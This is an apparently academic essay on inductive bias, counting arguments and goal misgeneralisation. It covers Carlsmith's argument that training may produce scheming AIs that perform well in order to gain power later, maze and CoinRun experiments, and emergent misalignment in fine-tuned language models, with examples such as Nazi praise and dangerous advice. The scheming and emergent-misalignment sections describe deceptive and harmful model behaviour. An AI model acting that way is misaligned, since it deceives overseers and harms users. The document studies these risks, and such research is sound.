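Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the structure of real data matches networks' preference for simplicity quite well in practice. The chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string can produce it is at most about one in 500,000. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real image collections and tables far below the size that random labels would need. Networks also seem to favour simple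 patterns even outside the field they were designed for. A type of network designed for images did well on tables of data rearranged as pictures, and the language model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose.

This is a good explanation of why learning from real data is possible. It also holds fairly well when the machine changes, because a saving of many thousands of bits on a large data set can exceed the constant c. But the lengths of two short moral rules may differ by only a few bits, so changing the machine can easily reverse their order. A general bias towards low complexity would count against "wrong-for-now" and similar inventions in most languages that people use, but it doesn't settle the guest's case.

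### Carlsmith's counting argument

The argument from numbers has had most influence in a debate about scheming. A schemer, in this sense, is an AI system that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training.
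2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because performing well now helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming would work, for example that a system can protect its goal from further training by behaving well.

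A scheming learner of moral verdicts might want only to collect stamps, and expect the judges to give it money and influence if it passes their tests. So it would also give the verdict they wanted about harmless lies. More varied cases would correct a learner with the wrong moral rule, but wouldn't expose a scheming one.

Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that is somewhat more capable than people, is aware of its own situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time to pursue goals.

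### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network that generalises well has to give particular answers to new questions, whereas one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. More functions therefore memorise than generalise, so by the counting argument, training should nearly always produce one that memorises. Belrose and Pope calculate the numbers for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions fail on other problems, but real networks do learn to add.

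They blame the principle of indifference, under which people give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides the possibilities. For instance, suppose that the moral learner's goal must fall under one of the headings in each row below.

| How someone divides the goals | Goals of a non-schemer | Goals of a schemer | Probability of a schemer if all are equal |
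|---|---|---|---|
| By final aim | judging acts | collecting stamps; collecting coins; making paper clips | 3/4 |
| By the rule behind the verdicts | "lies are wrong"; "harmful acts are wrong"; "wrong if both"; "wrong if either" | giving any verdict that leads to power | 1/5 |
| By whether the learner schemes | not scheming | scheming | 1/2 |

The rows describe the same learner. The first divides the schemers finely and puts all the non-schemers together, and the second does the reverse. Dividing both groups finely gives 3/7, and stamp collecting could be divided further by country. Carnap's probability for a blue ball changed in the same way when he divided the other colours.

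Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, and illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but natural selection would have equally favoured frogs that aimed at small black dots, since the dots were nearly always flies. They answer that a frog's goal isn't precise enough to distinguish flies from dots, and that training, like evolution, only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

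That answer is less comforting if the situations change. Among drifting specks of soot, the two aims would lead a frog to act differently, whether or not anything in its brain had represented the difference beforehand. In the discussion of the essay, one reader gave South Korea as a human example, where the birth rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman although evolution had selected people for having descendants.

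Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. Their objection doesn't justify so low a figure by itself, because schemers could be likely even if counting gives no reason to expect them. To argue that schemers are unlikely, they rely on brief arguments about the biases of neural networks.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used counting arguments, objected in the same discussion that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs that compute them. A function here pairs every question with an answer, and many programs can compute the same function.

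Suppose, for example, that a learner's memory holds 20 bits and that all 2^20 ways of filling it are equally likely. A simple rule that fits the training examples takes up 5 bits. The other 15 can have any values, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 ways of storing the rule. A list of the training examples takes up 15 bits and leaves 5 for arbitrary answers to new questions, so there are only 2^5 = 32 ways of storing the list with a set of answers. These 32 ways can produce as many as 32 different functions, but the simple rule is still 1,024 times as probable as all of them combined.

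Treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1 therefore favors simplicity, and this is also where Solomonoff's weight of 2^(−ℓ) comes from. In a later comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin." On this view, one can use a counting argument to predict both that networks will learn to add and that they will acquire unintended goals.

The critics responded that indifference about bits is a substantive assumption, and that nobody had shown that it describes neural networks. Hubinger said that the formal framework was meant to expose mistakes in reasoning, and granted that there was no airtight mathematical proof that deception is likely in neural networks. Carlsmith had already complained that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what "simple" means and how training selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of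 the code needed to write the algorithm that a network implements, which requires choosing a programming language.

Carlsmith also defended the hazy argument with an analogy. Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses gives little evidence about his taste in food. Carlsmith thinks that, similarly, the discovery that networks don't merely memorise need not make scheming much less likely.

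The conclusion about Bob is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge about restaurants. A town has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people there eat Chinese food, so counting restaurants gives a better guess than counting the three cuisines. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a list of possible goals.

In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* compared the dispute to Joseph Bertrand's paradox about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The question has no answer until you specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if you choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc.

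A defender replied that the possibilities for AI are a matter of fact, because they are all the ways of setting the numbers in an enormous neural network. According to the defender, some settings would produce a superintelligent system, but only a tiny fraction of those systems would be friendly to people. Someone would have to add a lot of specific information to the distribution to make friendly systems probable. The post's author answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still allowed that counts provide some evidence, but held that this evidence is weaker the less the count resembles the way people train AI systems.

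### What a count can establish

Once someone has fixed a language and a weight for each possibility in it, simplicity and counting arguments become ordinary calculations. They can prove that several goals fit the training data and show how probable each goal is under those weights. If a training procedure is known to be equally likely to pick any of the network's parameter settings that fit the data, counting those settings also predicts the procedure's results.

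Only experiments on a real procedure, or a theory of how it works, can show whether it behaves like this. For example, the figure of 8/9 for the guest's lie is a forecast about a particular machine only if there is reason to think that the machine learns as if it weighted rules by the length of their programs.

The counting argument still has some force. If many goals would produce the same behaviour in training, anyone who is confident of getting the intended one needs to explain what bias selects it. That networks learn addition shows that they have useful biases about addition, but it is weaker evidence about goals, particularly for a system that understands its training well enough to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

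### A person's values and a person's mistakes

A machine might learn values by watching what people do and working out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity does not solve this problem either. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number according to how much the person values it, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R).

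The machine sees only π. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone excludes no values. Suppose that the guest praises every soup. These are four of the explanations that fit:

| What the guest values | How the guest chooses |
|---|---|
| Pleasing cooks | picks the best means to it |
| Upsetting cooks | always picks the worst means to it |
| Nothing | praises soup whatever the reward |
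| The act of praising soup | does whatever has the highest reward at that moment |

A preference for short programs doesn't favour the first explanation over the others. Each of the last two can be built from a bare description of the guest's behaviour with only a few extra bits. That makes them among the simplest available, since any explanation reproduces the behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward function, and so can't be much simpler than the description. A realistic account of someone's values and biases would normally be more complex, because it contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't settle. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner reverse it back.

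These results also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true explanation would be the shortest in some language, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. They claim that simplicity won't pick out the true values in any language where a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. Most languages people use would meet this condition.

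More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict everything the person will do. This problem is therefore worse than the one about lying and harm, which a single verdict on a harmless lie would have decided. Suppose the judges condemn the guest. They may value honesty for its own sake, or they may care only about harm and have wrongly assumed that the flattery hurt the cook. The machine could ask them, but their answer would be more behaviour, which it could interpret only by assuming that they are sincere and know their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that no amount of observation could establish them. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions.

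## Goal misgeneralisation in trained agents

Simplicity and counting arguments are meant to predict a machine's goal before it is trained. Researchers can also train an agent on a task that two goals fit equally well, then test it in situations where the goals conflict. Since 2021 they have done this with well over a thousand small agents, mostly in video games and mazes. The results show which features the agents relied on, and a model with only two features accounts for some of the pattern.

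### A formal definition

In the definition that Friedl and colleagues give, U is the training objective, a function that scores what the agent does, and S is the set of conditions available for training. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. It is optimal for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected score. An agent's goal misgeneralises under new conditions if both of these statements are true:

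- Under every condition in S, the agent's policy is optimal for U.
- Under the new conditions, its policy is optimal for some other objective Ũ but scores very badly on U.

Suppose trainers reward a machine for condemning harmful acts and no others, and the training cases include only harmful lies and harmless truths. A machine that condemns all lies will have a perfect record in training. If users then ask it only about harmless white lies, it will condemn every one, which is correct by the standard "lies are wrong" but always mistaken by the trainers' standard.

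When training is ambiguous, so that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies throughout S, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. If an agent's policy is optimal for Ũ under all conditions, the ambiguity makes it optimal for U throughout training as well. This lemma assumes that training may produce any agent whose policy is optimal for U throughout training, so it may produce this one. If the two objectives diverge substantially, there is some condition outside S under which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U, and there the agent's goal misgeneralises.

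The unintended objective may be to agree with whoever gives the scores. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a human engineer scores a machine's answers about whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer will conclude" earn the same reward. The two objectives diverge on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and those mistakes follow a pattern the machine can learn, a machine must reproduce them to get a perfect score.

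Real agents are never exactly optimal, so experimenters use looser definitions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ask whether an agent's behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some reward or if it is a device with fixed responses. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits fixed responses. The calculation needs a prior over possible rewards, so the test for a wrong goal depends on which goals the experimenters already consider likely. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do the task well.

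### Measuring which predicates an agent projects

Goodman wanted to know which predicates people should project. Engineers can test which predicates a trained agent does project by building a situation in which the candidate predicates would lead to different behaviour. For example, they can ask a machine trained on the judges' verdicts about the guest's lie.

Researchers can sometimes tell what an agent has learned by inspecting its policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a list of branching yes-or-no tests. In its training task, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout but had not learned to reach the goal in general. Most agents are neural networks, which are harder to read, so researchers usually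 judge what they have learned from their behaviour.

Goodman's problem arises again when experimenters interpret an agent's behaviour, because they can run only a finite number of tests and they describe the results in their own predicates. Langosco and colleagues concluded that one of their agents had learned to move right, but acknowledged that it might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall. Their further tests supported "move right". But no test run today could rule out the hypothesis, analogous to "wrong-for-now", that the agent will move right until midnight and left afterwards.

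### Two features that always occur together

The simplest machine that could learn from the judges gives each act a value

V = w_L L + w_H H

where L is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 for a harmful act and 0 otherwise. The judges' verdicts supply the targets, 1 for wrong and 0 for acceptable. For a new act, the machine answers "wrong" if V is above 1/2 and "acceptable" if it is below.

The trainers use gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusting each in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. A harmless truth has the value 0 whatever the weights are, so only harmful lies lead to adjustments. For those, the squared error is ½(w_L + w_H − 1)², and its derivative with respect to each weight is the same. The weights therefore rise together until each reaches 1/2, where the error is zero.

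Many other pairs of weights fit the verdicts equally well, including (1, 0), which means "lies are wrong", and (0, 1), which means "harmful acts are wrong". Gradient descent from zero finds the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. This solution gives the guest's harmless lie a value of 1/2, halfway between "wrong" and "not wrong".

Now suppose the machine encodes harm a times as strongly as lying, so that a harmful act appears as the number a instead of 1. Each adjustment to w_H is then a times as large as the adjustment to w_L, so w_H is always a times w_L. Harm contributes a × w_H to the value, and training stops when the two contributions add up to 1:

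contribution of lying = 1/(1 + a²)

contribution of harm = a²/(1 + a²)

| Strength of harm relative to lying (a) | Contribution of harm | Contribution of lying, and so the value of the guest's lie | Answer about the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | acceptable |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | acceptable |

The strength is squared because a stronger feature gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger number. Strength in this sense is unrelated to moral importance, since a machine that recorded harm in cents instead of euros would encode it a hundred times as strongly. Repeating a feature also increases its effect, and nine identical copies of "harmful" have the same effect as a single copy three times as strong.

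More harmful lies in training would not change these figures, but harmless lies would, though perhaps slowly. Suppose a = 1, two of every hundred lies in training are harmless, and the judges accept those two. The only weights that fit every verdict are now 0 for lying and 1 for harm. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the general rule for the speed of such learning. The error in each independent pattern in the data shrinks as e^(−rκt), where t is training time, r is the learning rate and κ, the pattern's eigenvalue, measures how strongly the pattern is present. Here κ is about 1.97 for lying and harm occurring together and about 0.01 for the difference between them, so the machine learns the difference about 200 times more slowly. If the trainers stop once it is right about the harmful lies, the guest's lie will still have a value near 1/2.

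### Stronger features in larger networks

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the right answer from how available it is, meaning how easily a neural network can extract it. They trained networks on artificial data with two hidden features, either of which they could amplify. When both features predicted the answer equally well, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

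Linear models showed almost no such bias, which is compatible with the calculation above because Hermann and colleagues' two features also varied separately. Their data therefore determined a single best set of weights, whatever the scale of the features. In the moral example, lying and harm always occur together, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the scale of the features determines which one the model learns. The nonlinear networks were biased even though their data contained enough information to correct the bias.

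The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour helped to predict the answer. A standard network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. This may explain why image classifiers often rely on the background. In a well-known set of bird photographs that Lim and colleagues used, 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training images are in front of water, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues mostly concern the scenery.

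### The coin and the yellow line

At a conference in 2022, Langosco and colleagues presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in agents trained by reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

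An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, so the raw success rate can wrongly suggest partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. In a related experiment, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner helped less, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

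The experimenters also tested which of two visible features an agent would follow. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze, and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. If the trainers wanted the agent to seek lines, its goal had misgeneralised, but the reward had never distinguished lines from yellow things.

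Shah and colleagues added an example in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, an expert partner always showed the right order, so "follow your partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" required the same path. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they did not count as goal misgeneralisation.

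### Colour as the agents received it

"The agent prefers colour to shape" is a natural description of the result with the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a thousand agents to test this description. They first noticed that the original experiment shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. They then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the shrinking did not fully explain the result.

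The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it using either one. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, at least against a black background.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. Others, trained identically except for the random seed, still chose the gem. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, agents were about evenly split. The strength of an agent's preference for green in that test accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This is good evidence that the choice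 of grid matters, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

The agents' predicates did not quite match the experimenters' "yellow" and "line". Chance also played a larger part than testing one agent could show. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### How earlier training affects later goals

Jason Brown and Edward Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, examined many colours and shapes together, as well as the effect of learning one goal after another. The agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes towards a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring. Twelve agents were each trained to reach a different one of these twelve objects. Brown and Young then trained eight copies of each agent on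 a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

Brown and Young ran 100 trials per agent in each of 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that the agent had never encountered as a goal. Training did not require the agents' choices between two objects to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference in scores meaning a more reliable preference. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict preferences in the rest. Across a larger set of 298 agents, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

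Among the twelve agents trained on a single goal, shape usually outweighed colour, but the result depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents also kept their goals from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

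The two-feature model gives the same result if the second stage starts from the first stage's final weights. Suppose all features are equally strong and training continues until the goal has a value of 1.

| Training | Weight of "red" | Weight of "cross" | Weight of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

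After training on the red diamond, a red cross has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, and "red" and "cross" share it equally. Psychologists call this effect in animals blocking. For example, a rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In the model, training order makes no difference when the two goals have no feature in common, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in those cases.

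Their own model, called latent policy gradients, generalises this calculation. It represents an agent's preferences by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. A table of feature strengths, the same for all agents, determines how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The model has 57 adjustable parameters in total for 298 agents, each of which is a network with 4.8 million parameters. Of these agents, 190 trained with a distracting object in the maze.

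| Way of predicting the agents' choices | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignoring the order of the training stages | 0.153 |
| Ignoring the effect of one feature on another | 0.177 |
| Considering only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Giving every outcome the same probability | 0.368 |

An agent's history therefore helps a great deal in predicting what it will pursue, but the order of the stages adds little on average. A version fitted only to agents with one goal was also fairly good at predicting the choices of agents with two goals. The experiments used one kind of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and each agent had only one set of random starting numbers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that a second set would have changed some individual preferences, although the broad patterns are based on many agents.

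### Why one maze favoured colour and another shape

Agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose goals by colour, while Brown and Young's usually chose by shape. The fitted feature strengths suggest that these results conflict less directly than they seem to. If we leave out the small starting value, these strengths imply that training divides a goal's value between its colour and shape as follows.

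| Training goal | Share of the colour | Share of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Black diamond | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The answer changes from cross to diamond and from red to black, so no general rule about colour and shape would cover even this one maze. Comparing a thin yellow line with a yellow gem is a different case.

Yellow also occupied two of the three grids, whereas Brown and Young's red and blue occupied one each. A feature that appears twice is stronger, just as "harmful" was when it had extra copies. The line was a weak feature in the original maze because it was often invisible. Both facts would favour colour. But the two experiments also differed in their networks, backgrounds and image sizes, and nobody has changed these one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

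### How far the comparison with Carnap's systems holds

The features that a network can extract play the role of Carnap's primitive predicates, since they determine which past cases count as similar to the new one. But Carnap's predicates only drew distinctions, such as whether a thing was blue, and listing "blue" twice would have added no cells and changed no probabilities. A network's generalisation also depends on how strongly and how many times it encodes each distinction.

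Carnap's λ has a close counterpart. Trainers often add a penalty for large weights, known as weight decay. In the two-feature machine, let the penalty be m/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and let the judges condemn n harmful lies. Minimising the total squared error plus the penalty gives another harmful lie the value

n/(n + λ), where λ = m/(1 + a²)

Carnap's rule for a property found in all n observed cases is (n + λw/k)/(n + λ). The machine's formula is the same, except that it has 0 in place of the relative width, w/k. If the penalty pulls the weights towards a starting point other than zero, the value the machine initially gave the act appears where w/k does in Carnap's rule. A stronger penalty therefore works like a larger λ, and the starting value works like relative width.

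Carnap calculated relative width by counting cells, but its counterpart in a network, the starting value, comes from random numbers or earlier training. Carnap's λ was one number for the whole language, whereas its counterpart depends on how strongly the network encodes the act in question. Without a penalty, how far the network moves from its starting value depends on how long it is trained, so repeating the same ten verdicts affects the result even though it adds no evidence.

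Unlike Carnap's methods, the machine can also learn from partial likeness. Under c*, verdicts on harmful lies had no effect on the probability that a harmless lie was wrong. In the two-feature machine, they raise the value for a harmless lie from 0 towards 1/(1 + a²), because both acts are lies. This is the kind of analogy Hesse wanted, but it makes the machine sensitive to a change of predicates that did not affect c*. Suppose the engineers replace one feature with "paired", which applies to acts that are both lies and harmful, or neither. With features of equal strength and no penalty, gradient descent from zero gives these results.

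| Features | Weights after training | Value of the guest's lie | Probability under c* that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lie", "harmful" | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "lie", "paired" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "harmful", "paired" | 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The machine is insensitive to other changes, such as replacing "lie" and "harmful" with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This rotates the space of features without altering the distances between acts, so the machine would give the same answers. The methods are therefore invariant under different changes of language.

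The comparison is weakest on when the predicates are fixed and whether the order of the evidence matters. Carnap's user fixed the predicates before considering any evidence, and exchangeability made the order of the evidence irrelevant. A network learns most of its features from the data. Lim and colleagues' exponential rule assumes that the features stay as they were at the start, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide networks. In ordinary networks the features change during training, so earlier evidence affects how the network represents later evidence. The order of the evidence can also matter, as it did for the agents that learned about red crosses and red diamonds.

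Carnap's user could also inspect the list of predicates and revise it. Engineers influence a network's features through choices that may seem unrelated to its goal, such as the image format or the task the network learned first. Langosco and colleagues chose a yellow line and an ordinary image format, and another team needed more than a thousand agents to show how much those choices affected what the agents pursued.

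## What language models learn from narrow training examples

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The agents in the mazes had only a few colours and shapes to go by, but a language model already has features for topic, tone, honesty and intention before anyone gives it a task. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers can keep those examples the same and vary how the prompt describes them, which concepts the model can use, or which model learns from them.

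### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice as examples. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

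To measure misalignment, a second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 that the team had registered in advance. The rate also varies between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

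Each training answer was insecure code, a harmful answer, and the sort of thing a malicious assistant would write. These descriptions fit all 6,000 examples equally well, just as "lie" and "harmful" both fitted every act the judges condemned. But when asked how to make a quick buck, a model that has learned only to write insecure code will answer normally, while one that has learned to act like a malicious assistant may recommend fraud.

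Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why training produces the general habit when the narrow one also fits the data. They argued that the general solution is easier to learn. Drake and Eberstadt describe it as the solution with the lower training error, and other researchers cite the group's earlier work to suggest that it is also more stable. The two-feature machine suggests one way the general solution could be more efficient. To reach a target of 1 with a single feature of strength a, the machine needs a weight of 1/a, so a feature encoded three times as strongly needs a third of the change. If a model encodes "malicious" more strongly than "careless about security in Python", a small adjustment to the first may have the same effect as a large adjustment to the second.

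The preference for the general solution also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code in two ways. Full training adjusted all the weights. Low-rank adaptation left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them, whose rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Low-rank training made 3.4 per cent of answers misaligned, and full training 0.3 per cent. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent, while insecure code became more common, though unevenly. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that when training can change a model only in limited ways, it adjusts a general feature the model already has, and that less restricted training can build a narrow solution. But models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no such peak in misalignment at low rank, and full training on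 bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of answers misaligned.

### Explanations without a malicious character

Erosion of safety training was not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment in the models tested. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends a version of the view that fine-tuning wears away safety training, whatever the examples are about. But in control experiments by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on secure code written in answer to the same requests did not cause broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, back towards their state before safety training. The movement was about equally direct for secure and insecure code and for both training methods, but only low-rank training on insecure code produced broad misalignment.

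Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a better rival explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 questions from real users lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful the closer a question was to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Models that were merely told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code with the same content, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

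This is good evidence against a complete change of character. The dependence on predicates remains, because the distance between two prompts depends on the features the model uses to encode them, just as the distance between two acts changed when "paired" replaced "harmful". When Li and colleagues added random tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of a question, the misalignment rate changed a lot, but distance no longer predicted the results.

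Some of the reported effects may come from the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, tracks eight kinds of behaviour and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in what they do wrong. It also warns that readers who see only a single rate can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The cure depended largely on the length of the responses, because the models had been learning from length as well as from whether the answers were good or bad. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

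### The same answers with a different explanation

In their other control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Models fine-tuned on this data showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. As with Goodman's ball machine, describing the same events differently supported a different prediction. But when Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often than the others.

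Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this kind of redescription into a training method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then remove it when they test the model. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

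Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This resembles blocking, in which an agent that already valued red learned less about crosses from a red cross. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, only the capitals remain to be learned. A separate test supports this explanation. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations.

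The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, and the models still learned to write the code. Training on harmless answers in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, and the same instruction reduced it.

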